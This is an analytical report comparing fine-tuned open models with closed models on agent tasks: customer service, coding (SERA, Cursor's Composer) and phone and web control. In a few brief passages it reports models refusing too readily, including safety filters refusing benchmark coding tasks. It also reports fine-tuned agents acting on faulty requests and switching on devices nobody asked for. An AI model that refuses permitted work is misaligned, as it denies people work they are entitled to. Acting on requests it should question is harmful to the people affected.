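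The result here also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GPT-5 scored 72.2 on ACEBench, below the trained model, and on the telecom tasks the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A paper that tested only one of these closed models could have reported that the trained model won.

The training data may also have been closer to the test than its thousand domains suggest. Fang and colleagues remark that when their pipeline generated databases and code for τ-bench's own domains, its output closely matched the official versions. This is less of a problem for a company, which knows its own tools and would train on exactly those, but it makes the scores weak evidence of performance with unfamiliar tools. The 30-billion-parameter model's rise from 74.2 to 81.5 on the Chinese version of ACEBench is some evidence of wider benefit.

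Scores fell on one part of ACEBench, which gives the agent faulty or incomplete requests that it should question instead of acting on. The 30-billion-parameter model dropped from 86.7 to 82.7 and the 4-billion one from 84.7 to 76.7. Perhaps a model trained almost entirely on requests that can be fulfilled gets worse at spotting the ones that can't. Together with the stock refusals, this suggests that fine-tuning can easily make a model too quick to act or too quick to refuse.

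Both sides have improved since. Sierra puts the ceiling for text agents on its benchmark at about 85%, which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reach. The older GPT-4.1 scores 54%. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* page, which collects published scores, lists several general-purpose open models with similar or higher scores, including GLM-5 at 89.7 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 81.2, but marks them all as unverified. If these scores are accurate, an open model about the size of the largest AgentScaler now does much better than it on retail and airline tasks, with no extra training by the user.

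The training still has some value, since the makers of general models have taken up similar methods. Fang and colleagues mention that the developers of Kimi K2, a very large open model, also used simulated tools to generate training data. A company that downloads a recent open model already gets some of this training, so any further gain from fine-tuning has to come from what is specific to its own work.

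Scores for prompted agents on this benchmark have had problems too. Princeton withdrew the few-shot results from its leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* in December 2025 because the worked examples in the prompt included items from the test. To make such mistakes easier to catch, Sierra marks an entry on its *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* as verified only if the submitter supplies the full trajectories.

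### Searching one collection

A support agent that answers from a company's own documents also has a fixed set of tools and a bounded subject, but it can still be very hard to build. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 documents, where the average task draws on 18.6 of them and needs 9.5 tool calls. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the top score, passing 37.4% of tasks on the first try. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. In the original test, the best result was about 40% even when the researchers gave the agent those documents. Policies interact, and some procedures are written down only in documents the agent hasn't searched for.

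Sierra's results cover prompted frontier models, so they don't show what training would add, but its analysis of the trajectories suggests what training would have to teach. Weak agents searched only once, at the start, while strong ones searched again when the customer brought up something new. RFT on a search task can in principle reward searching again. AWS AI Labs' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports significant gains on document search from fairly small amounts of data. But *AgenticQwen* (2026), which trains small models for industrial tool use, warns that deep-search tasks need longer contexts than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can handle.

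### A production case: Intercom

Intercom sells a customer-service agent named Fin, which handles about two million conversations a week. Closed models used to write Fin's answers, first a version of GPT and later Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes replacing Claude with Apex 1.0, a model that the company's AI group trained on its customer-service data.

The main measure is the resolution rate, the share of customer issues that the agent settles without a human. According to figures that Intercom supplied and VentureBeat published, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. On its own pages, Intercom describes the lead over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as a 2.8% higher resolution rate, which is the same 2-point gap relative to 71.1%. Intercom also reports that Apex 1.0 had 65% fewer hallucinations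 (invented statements) than Sonnet 4.6.

Intercom ran the test, chose the measure and sells the winner, and outsiders can't check the data. It did have enough traffic to detect a difference of 2 points, which most public tests can't. The announcement also mentions a large gaming customer whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. That gain is larger than 2 points partly because the agent had been running on Sonnet 4.0, an older model than those in the main comparison, and partly because Intercom picked the customer.

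Intercom left the base model out of its comparison, as Cursor did with Composer, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown. Intercom doesn't name the base model, though it argues in the announcement that open-weight models are now good enough to start from.

The company has since released Apex 2.0 and claims on Fin's model page that it gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. The company credits both a stronger base model and new training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Another new model, for multi-step requests, gets 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best closed model the company tried for that work. These are relative figures, so 15% could mean a rise from 40% to 46% or from 60% to 69%.

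Intercom's smaller models are more convincing because their tasks are narrow and don't need a general-purpose model. One decides whether to pass a conversation to a human, with a reported accuracy above 98% and half a second less delay than a large language model. Others detect the customer's language or judge whether a reply was positive.

### The argument for small models

Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA generalize this intuition, arguing that small language models are the future of agents. They define a small model as one that runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. Their paper contains no experiments of its own, and Belcak calls it a position piece in Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*. The argument rests on four premises, and other researchers have since tested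 parts of each.

**Agents use only a narrow part of what a model can do**, because a long prompt confines a general model to a few skills. Belcak and colleagues estimated that, in three open-source agents, specialised small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They didn't test these estimates by replacing the models.

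Kasnesis and colleagues did something close to that. Their home-automation agent calls a model to classify the request, pick a type of action, control devices, plan longer automations and write code for them. They ran 280 cases through seven local models and two closed ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, without fine-tuning any of them. The best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, was statistically indistinguishable from both closed models on everything except writing code, where it scored 80% against 94% and 100%. On controlling devices, Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where the two models disagreed, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the premise looks right for this system, since most of the calls were easy.

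The claim that small models are good enough for that part is less well supported. Gemma 4 26B is above the 10-billion-parameter cutoff, although it uses only about 4 billion parameters for any one token. The best model clearly below the cutoff, Gemma 4 E4B, kept up with Sonnet 5 on classifying requests and picking actions, but it scored 82% against Sonnet 5's 99% on controlling devices and 50% against 84% on planning.

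A model that does well on one tool-calling test can do poorly on another. Belcak and colleagues cite the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 as a small model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. But in Fang and colleagues' tests, it scored 34.8 on ACEBench, while the untuned Qwen3-8B scored 65.9. xLAM-2 scored zero on the faulty and incomplete requests.

Fine-tuning does not always make a small model reliable enough. After training, AgentScaler's 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 on τ-bench retail, compared with GPT-5's 78.3. This is a counterexample to Belcak and colleagues, who argue that a company can easily fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough. They were replying to the standard objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation because ability grows with size.

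Their other reply is that agents break hard problems into simple steps, where a large model's deeper understanding is of little use. But more steps also mean more chances to fail. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives the example of a small model that gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one that does so 99% of the time. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, the small model finishes it 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time and the large one 82%.

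Suppose the small model uses a tenth of the energy per step, and the operator repeats failed attempts until one succeeds. The small model's energy use per completed task, as a fraction of the large one's, is then

0.1 × (0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ

for a task of n steps. For a five-step refund this is about an eighth, so the small model is far ahead. The two break even at around 56 steps, and beyond that the large model uses less. Fine-tuning that raised the small model's reliability from 95% to 97% per step would move the break-even point to about 113 steps, which is a good reason to train even when the small model is already winning. In a pilot with 15 open models on two synthetic tasks, the predicted crossover fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, and a shop that has refunded the wrong customer may disagree.

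**Small models fit better into software.** An agent's tool requests have to follow an exact format, and Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained only on that format will make fewer format errors than a general one. That is plausible, and SFT is good at teaching format, but format is only a small part of getting a request right. When Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices that didn't exist in the house, Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smaller models, switched something on in 87.2% of cases. Of the 70 wrong commands the models issued on such requests, 53 were correctly formatted but named a real device other than the one requested.

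**Small models are cheaper to run.** Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They concede that a company running its own model may struggle to keep its hardware busy, which could cancel the saving. The steps an agent takes also affect the cost, since Siraj and Barbati's argument about energy also applies to money.

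The evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's title. In a later post, NVIDIA says that large models should still handle work that needs a generalist, while small ones do most of the rest. Kasnesis and colleagues tested that arrangement on a live installation, with a person judging 46 requests. Excluding three that failed for reasons unrelated to the models, the agent succeeded on 39 of 43 when Sonnet 5 handled every call, 39 when Sonnet 5 handled only planning and code, and 35 when local models did everything. Sonnet 5 also made mistakes. For example, when asked to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the local models replied that there was no door sensor.

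The local models wrote ordinary Python about as well as the closed models did. Their trouble with code came mostly from a few odd rules in the home-automation framework, which the prompt explained with examples of right and wrong usage. This is close to the ideal case for fine-tuning, because the unusual rules are fixed and a program can check whether the code runs, but Kasnesis and colleagues didn't test this by training a model.

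## Can a fine-tuned open model match closed models at software engineering?

Software engineering is less repetitive than customer service. One task may be to fix a bug in a payment form, and the next to change two hundred files. But a company's code changes slowly and its programmers use the same tools every day, so a model can specialise in the code or in the tools.

Two teams tried this in 2026. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI cheaply trained a model on the code of individual software projects, and it roughly matched the open model used as its teacher. Cursor used far more computing power to train a model for its own coding tool. That model came within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Cursor's own benchmark but trailed it by 13 points on a public test.

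### Training on one codebase

A company's private code repository contains conventions and helper functions that general models were not trained on, so a prompted model has to look them up again for every task. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SERA* that this should favour open models, because a company can train one on its own code and store that knowledge in the weights.

The obstacle is training data. The usual method is to break working code on purpose, have a teacher model repair it, and keep the trajectory if the project's automated tests pass again. That only works where the tests are thorough. Shen and colleagues' alternative, soft-verified generation, needs no tests:

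1. A script picks a function in the repository and tells the teacher that there is a bug related to it, drawing the kind of bug from a list of 51. Nobody has checked that the bug exists.
2. The teacher explores the code and changes something, often tidying a function or improving its documentation. The result is a trajectory and a patch, which is a list of lines added and removed.
3. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of the note that programmers attach when they propose one.
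4. The teacher starts afresh with only that description and tries to reproduce the change, which gives another trajectory and another patch.
5. A script compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison produces a score

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ is the original patch and P₂ the reconstruction. If the original has ten lines and the reconstruction contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" when r is 1 and "soft-verified" when it is between 0 and 1.

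The check made very little difference. They trained models on trajectories with different minimum values of r, including 0, and scores on SWE-bench Verified stayed within 2.9 points of each other at up to 7,400 trajectories. A significance test gave p = 0.066, close enough to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that there could be a small effect. Their explanation is that a model can learn from even a wrong attempt how to navigate a codebase and turn a request into an edit. Similarly, *Terminal-World* found that failed attempts were worth keeping.

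The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. Deleting it from 4,200 trajectories and keeping only the tool requests lowered the student's score from 41.0% to 23.0%.

### Repository-specific data against general data

To imitate a company with a private codebase, Shen and colleagues used the three public projects with the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified: Django (a website framework, 231 tasks), Sympy (an algebra library, 75) and Sphinx (a documentation tool, 44). For each project, they generated trajectories from five points in its history and trained the open Qwen3-32B on 8,000 of them, using only SFT. The training data contained nothing about the issues in the test.

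They also varied α, the share of training trajectories that came from Django rather than general coding data. The student reached the teacher's 51.2% on the Django tasks with about 8,000 trajectories when all of them came from Django (α = 1), but hadn't reached it with 16,000 when none did (α = 0). Mixtures in between did better the more Django data they contained, and the effect of α was already statistically significant at 1,500 trajectories (p = 0.003).

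So for an agent that works on one codebase, training on data from that codebase is better than training on twice as much data from elsewhere. The result is strongest for Django, where a model trained on 10,000 general trajectories in another run scored 45.6%, 6.6 points below the Django specialist. On Sympy, the general model scored 48.9%, 2.2 points below the Sympy specialist, a difference of fewer than two of the 75 tasks.

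The claim that the student matched its teacher is weaker. The table shows the published scores, the same recipe's scores with unfiltered trajectories, and the teacher's scores.

| Repository | Specialised student, as published | Specialised student, no filter | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| Sympy | 51.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Sphinx | 37.1 | 32.3 | 43.5 |

The published scores all use filters, such as dropping trajectories whose patches exceed 40 lines. The best filter differed between repositories, and for each repository Shen and colleagues reported the highest score from the three settings they tried, as measured on the test tasks themselves. A company would have to choose its filter without those test results. Without filtering, the student was a little behind the teacher on two repositories and far behind on Sphinx. Shen and colleagues are highly confident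 that specialised data works better than general data, but have low confidence that the student matches the teacher, because the error bars overlap.

### The teacher was an open model

The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, so matching it doesn't mean matching a closed model. Shen and colleagues put it at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was several generations old by the time they published. They preferred an open teacher because they could run it themselves, and because companies with closed models often hide their models' full reasoning. GLM-4.5-Air was also a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their tests, although the two solve about as many tasks.

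The experiments on the three repositories included no closed model, so the gap between the fine-tuned and closed models there is unknown. None of the paper's experiments test its claim that any team can cheaply build a small model that outperforms frontier systems on its own code.

The lift and gap rule can be applied roughly to the whole of SWE-bench Verified. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored 24.4%. SERA-32B, the general version of the trained model, learned from a stronger open teacher, GLM-4.6, and scored 49.5%, a lift of 25 points. Cursor's researchers quote 74.9% for GPT-5, so the gap between it and the untrained model is about 50 points, twice the lift. Some of that gap may not reflect a difference in ability, because the harnesses differed and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. I would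 still be surprised if memorised answers accounted for half of it.

The specialised students' tie with their teacher holds only when both have a small context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Shen and colleagues trained and mainly tested their models with a window of about 32,000 tokens, which is small for an agent that has to read source files. With twice that window, GLM-4.5-Air rose from 50.5% to 57.4% on the full benchmark. Devstral-Small-2, an open coding model with only 24 billion parameters, rose from 50.0% at 32,000 tokens to 68.0% at 256,000. The students fell behind Devstral at 64,000 tokens, which the researchers attribute to having trained them only on shorter text.

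It is hard to say whether specialisation would look better or worse on a truly private codebase. Django is one of the best-known Python projects, so Qwen3 had almost certainly trained on its code before specialisation. The student would have more to learn from a private codebase, but the teacher would also be less familiar with it and might produce worse trajectories.

Shen and colleagues note that a student trained this way can't get far ahead of its teacher, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the only way forward for a model with no stronger teacher. Learning without a teacher is also hard. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write short Lua programs, predict their output, and train on the real output of those it mispredicted. Its accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds, but the same loop produced no gain on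 repository tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter agent.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, had the money for large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the result. Cursor compared three open models as starting points and chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. The selection tests covered coding knowledge, the ability to keep track of a file through dozens of edits, and how well each model predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor also considered how fast each model ran in service.

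The researchers began with **continued pretraining**, training Kimi K2.5 on a large mix of data, most of it code, and ending with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped, they gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher reward afterwards. Three versions of one small model aren't much evidence, but the experiment does separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek credited its mathematics result to web text and GRPO together.

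Cursor then did **reinforcement fine-tuning** in almost the same harness that its customers use. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, with the tools that the agent has in Cursor's editor. Some of those tools, such as searching a codebase by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of its production system for training. The researchers deliberately made the training harness stricter in a few places, for example by rejecting sloppy tool requests that the real product would accept.

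The algorithm resembles GRPO, but the researchers dropped the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts all solve the task, four with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.98 because they wrote more than necessary. The standard deviation is 0.01, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, and the update treats a trivial difference in style almost like the difference between success and failure. Without the division, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01.

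Those small differences exist because Cursor rewards style and communication as well as correct code, and penalises habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. The researchers also watched for new bad habits during training and added rewards to correct them. At one point the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it nearly stopped using tools other than the terminal.

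Another addition is a **length penalty**, which the researchers subtract from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the effort in one attempt, including tokens, tool requests and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. Wasted effort on an easy task therefore raises the penalty a lot, while a few more steps on a hard task that needs hundreds raise it very little. With a flat penalty per step, the model might learn to give up early on long tasks. With this one, it learned some ways to save effort, such as making several tool requests at once.

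Long tasks also overflow the context window. Composer learns to summarise its work when that happens and continue from the summary. The final reward also applies to the tokens in the summary, so summaries that lose vital details become less likely.

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5, built on the same base model, on 18 May. It attributes part of the improvement to "targeted RL with textual feedback". According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), this gives the model feedback at the step where it went wrong, which addresses the crude credit assignment of ordinary GRPO. Cursor has also used its customers' reactions as a reward signal, at times releasing an improved version of the model several times a day.

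Calling this fine-tuning is a stretch. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that it did 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, so its further training used more than five times as much computation as Moonshot used to train the open model. Composer shows what a well-funded company with millions of coding sessions to learn from can build on an open model, but it's a poor guide to what a team with a few GPUs should expect.

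### Lift and gap on CursorBench

In one published CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded. The agent must work out from the code and production logs that a build tool has mistranslated one line. CursorBench requests are vaguer than those in public tests, and the solutions are longer. In the version that Cursor's technical report describes, the median request had 390 characters and the median solution changed 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench.

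The table gives version 3.1 scores as of July 2026, when Cursor listed 36 combinations of model and effort setting. Scores from other versions aren't comparable because version 3.1 added tasks such as code review and planning and changed some of the grading. Composer 2, for example, scored 61.3% on version 3 and 52.2% on version 3.1.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Points above Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
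| Kimi K2.5, the base model | 31.9 | |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | 20.3 (lift) |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 31.3 (lift) |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 59.2 | 27.3 (gap) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3 | 32.4 (gap) |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9 | 41.0 (gap) |

Composer 2.5 has a lift of 31.3 points. The gap to GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting is 32.4, so by the rule the tuned model loses by 1.1 points. I'd call that a tie, since Cursor itself warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. The tuned model beats GPT-5.5 at medium, the default setting in Cursor, by 4 points. It clearly loses to Anthropic's Fable 5, by nearly 10 points. Composer 2.5 cost far less per task than GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.

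Composer 2.5's 31.3-point gain over Kimi K2.5 overstates its advantage over open models, because Kimi K2.5 came last of the 36 entries and other open models in the table had improved a lot without Cursor's training. Moonshot's own Kimi K2.7 Code scored 52.7%, about the same as Composer 2, so Moonshot's later releases had improved on Kimi K2.5 about as much as Cursor's first round of training had. The best open model in the table was GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, which scored 54.6% at maximum effort, 8.6 points below Composer 2.5. That gap was the relevant one for somebody deciding in July whether to use Cursor's model or an untuned open one.

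### How much is home advantage?

Cursor wrote CursorBench, took the tasks from its own product and ran every model in its own harness. Public tests are an imperfect check on the results. The next table compares CursorBench scores with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains real software issues in several programming languages. On the public tests, Cursor measured its own models and Kimi K2.5, and used the scores that the makers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reported.

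| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 69.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 77.8 | 80.5 |

GPT-5.5 leads Composer 2.5 by 1.1 points on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, and by 13.4 on Terminal-Bench. But Composer is 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so its strength doesn't seem limited to Cursor's own tasks. Opus 4.7 leads Composer by less than 2 points on all three tests. If CursorBench gave Composer a large unfair advantage, Composer should have beaten Opus there. Terminal-Bench may suit GPT-5.5. Cursor's researchers say that many Terminal-Bench tasks, such as computing chess moves, are puzzles that working programmers seldom meet. They have an interest in saying so, but the criticism is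 fair, because the test covers much besides software engineering.

The harness probably explains a good part of the difference. For some older models, the technical report gives both a score in Cursor's harness and the score the maker published. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 66.5% in Cursor's harness and 75.1% in OpenAI's published results. The figures were 64.8% and 77.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex, and 60.5% and 62.2% for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 lost as much as these models did, it would score between 70% and 81% in Cursor's harness and lead Composer 2.5 by 1 to 12 points. Some of the loss came from OpenAI's safety filters, which refused five of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and three with GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor counted these refusals as failures.

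The measured lift also depends on the harness. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot reported 73.0%. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, so its lift is 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement and 0.7 by Moonshot's. Cursor's researchers describe the two models as similar on this test. Some of what Composer 2 learned was apparently how to work in Cursor's harness as well as Kimi K2.5 already worked in Moonshot's. The choice of baseline score matters less on Terminal-Bench, where the lift is 14.4 points by one measurement and 10.9 by the other.

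SERA depends on its training harness in the same way. Shen and colleagues generated their data in the SWE-agent harness, and to use the model in Claude Code they had to write a program to translate between the two, including the whitespace in tool results. Where the formats didn't match, the model could get stuck checking edits that were already correct.

The fair comparison depends on the buyer. For a programmer choosing a model within Cursor, it is CursorBench, where every model runs in Cursor's harness. For someone choosing between whole products, it is a test of each model in its maker's own harness, and there GPT-5.5 had a clear lead on Terminal-Bench. The outside test by Artificial Analysis, in which Composer 2.5 trailed the best closed models by 3 or 4 points, falls between the two. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's freely downloadable weights, but the result is a closed model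 offered only through Cursor's own products, so nobody outside Cursor can separate the model from the harness.

### What Cursor offers now

SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. The editor's agent harness is still in use and now also runs SpaceX's terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. OpenAI's models also remain available for now, after a cut-off planned for 12 November was postponed.

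Composer 2.5, the current Composer, still builds on Kimi K2.5, but Cursor's strongest in-house models no longer start from an open base. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had told corporate customers that the company was training a model from scratch in the Colossus data centre to compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By 8 July, Cursor had removed the documentation for Composer 2 and was offering both Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 as its own models (Tech Dev Notes, 2026, *Cursor Docs*).

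I don't think this shows that open bases are a dead end for anyone who wants to compete at the very top. When Cursor's researchers wrote up Composer 2, they thought it was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability and saw plenty of room to improve it. Cursor then gained access to one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, and the head start from an open model matters much less with that much computing power. Cursor had planned for its from-scratch model to use ten times as much total computation as before.

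Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of 36 entries on CursorBench 3.1 in July but ranks much lower on version 3.2. In the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, customers praised it as cheap and good enough for everyday coding, though one already found it a bit outdated. A staff member replied that the company would keep supporting Composer 2.5 and still planned new models of that size, but didn't say whether the next one would start from an open model.

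## Which is better at operating websites, phones and computers?

Fine-tuning helps a lot when an agent has to use screens designed for people, for example to book a hotel or change a phone setting. In tests on recorded demonstrations from 2023 and 2024, small fine-tuned models beat much larger prompted ones by wide margins. On live websites, the open models that Microsoft trained for the job in 2026 beat several closed models from 2025 on one of the main tests, but the closed model used as their teacher is still well ahead.

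### What the agent sees and does

Suppose the agent has to reorder the kettle shop's stock on the supplier's website because the supplier offers no tools for agents. At each step, the model gets a description of the current screen and outputs one action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, going back or stopping.

The description can be the page's HTML, which is complete but very long, or the accessibility tree, a shorter list of buttons, fields and labels that browsers and phones keep for screen readers. The tree's quality depends on the app's developers. A screenshot shows what a person would see but doesn't list the buttons, so the model has to output the coordinates of its click. Some harnesses use the tree to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, so the model can answer with a number.

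Training should improve grounding, which means turning an instruction like "click Save" into the right spot on the screen. The web has plenty of text but very few records of people clicking, so general models are trained on few examples of grounding. The right answer is exact, so a program can check it. Examples are easy to generate, because the accessibility tree gives the position of each element in a screenshot. Agents also need grounding at nearly every step on every site.

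*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on browsing trajectories and grounding examples, which raised its score on ScreenSpot, a test of finding elements in screenshots, from 82.6% to 86.7%. The gain was small because the base model was already good at this. The trained model found text on web pages more than 90% of the time, but icons only about 82% of the time.

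### Two tests on recorded demonstrations

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, tested whether an agent can handle websites that its training data left out. Crowdworkers thought up 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and recorded themselves doing them, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. The team saved every page, which held 1,135 elements on average. They then set aside test tasks at increasing distances from the training data:

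- **Cross-task:** 252 new tasks, mostly on familiar websites
- **Cross-website:** 177 tasks on new websites in familiar fields, such as travel and shopping
- **Cross-domain:** 912 tasks in two fields missing from the training data

On Mind2Web, a small model first cut each page down to its most promising elements, and a larger one chose among them. When the larger one was a fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model, it got 52.0% of steps right on the cross-task set, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in new fields. Prompted GPT-4 got 36.2%, 30.1% and 26.4%, but was tested on only 50 tasks from each set. The tuned model's score fell 13 points on new websites and no further in new fields. GPT-4's score also fell on new websites, although it had no Mind2Web training, so those sites were probably harder in themselves. The tuned model's 52.0% may also be too high, because *AdaptAgent* (2024) notes that many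 cross-task test tasks closely resemble tasks in the training set.

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* addresses the same question for phones, with enough data to estimate how many demonstrations a team would need. Twenty annotators at Google DeepMind spent a year recording 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 Android apps. The dataset, AndroidControl, has a high-level instruction for each task, such as setting an alarm for Saturday morning, and a low-level one for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". Low-level instructions test little besides grounding, while high-level ones also require planning.

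The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune PaLM 2S, a small Google model, and gave every model the screen as text. PaLM 2S is closed, so the experiment compares fine-tuning with prompting but doesn't compare open models with closed ones. The table shows the percentage of steps each model got right on test tasks drawn from the same mix as the training data.

| Model | High-level instructions | Low-level instructions |
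|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, zero-shot | 19.5 | 45.5 |
| Best zero-shot | 42.1 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 56.7 (PaLM 2L) |
| Best few-shot (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 41.8 | 53.3 |
| PaLM 2S, tuned on 1,000 demonstrations | 54.8 | 76.6 |
| PaLM 2S, tuned on all 13,604 training demonstrations | 71.5 | 86.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the open model's score on high-level instructions by 52 points, which easily covered the 22.6 points by which it had trailed the prompted closed model. The tuned model led by a similar margin on low-level instructions. Tuning on as few as five demonstrations matched the best prompted model on low-level instructions, but matching it on high-level ones took somewhat more than a hundred, and a thousand were plenty. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 24.4% to 41.8% on high-level instructions, but adding a hundred did no better.

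The researchers also tested the tuned model on apps, tasks and whole app categories that the training data left out.

| Test steps | High-level, 1,000 demonstrations | High-level, all | Low-level, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 57.6 | 70.8 | 83.2 |
| Unseen apps | 51.1 | 58.5 | 78.5 |
| Unseen tasks | 51.7 | 59.6 | 77.3 |
| Unseen categories | 50.2 | 57.4 | 76.8 |

Training on almost fourteen times as much data raised the score on high-level instructions by 13 points on familiar material, but by only 7 or 8 on new material. Low-level accuracy held up much better, which suggests that grounding carries over to new apps more readily than planning does. Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 64 also helped only on familiar material, adding 5 points on high-level steps there and none on unfamiliar ones, so the extra capacity apparently went into details of the training apps.

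In 2024, the tuned model still scored 58.5% on unseen apps, well above the 42.1% that the best prompted model scored on the familiar mix.

Accuracy rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. For high-level instructions, a line through the published scores gives about 13 more points for every tenfold increase in data on familiar material, and about 9 on new material. The researchers extended their own lines to estimate how much data a reliable agent would need:

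| Target | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of complete five-step tasks | 2 million | 150 million |

The last row assumes 99% accuracy per step, because a five-step task then succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The 150 million figure is about ten thousand times the size of AndroidControl. The estimates are very rough, because they extend a trend up to four orders of magnitude past the data and assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake. The difference between the two columns is more believable than any single number in them.

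The tuned model had other weaknesses that more data might not fix. On high-level instructions, it detected the end of a task only 38.6% of the time, and often kept scrolling. It also got 82.5% of high-level steps right in Google's apps but 58.7% in other companies' apps, whose accessibility trees tend to be worse.

### Why recorded and live scores can disagree

At each step of a recorded test, the model receives the screen that a human demonstrator reached and has to predict the demonstrator's next action. Even after a wrong prediction, the next step starts from the correct screen. In a live test, the agent operates a real website or device, has to deal with the results of its own actions, and gets credit for the final result.

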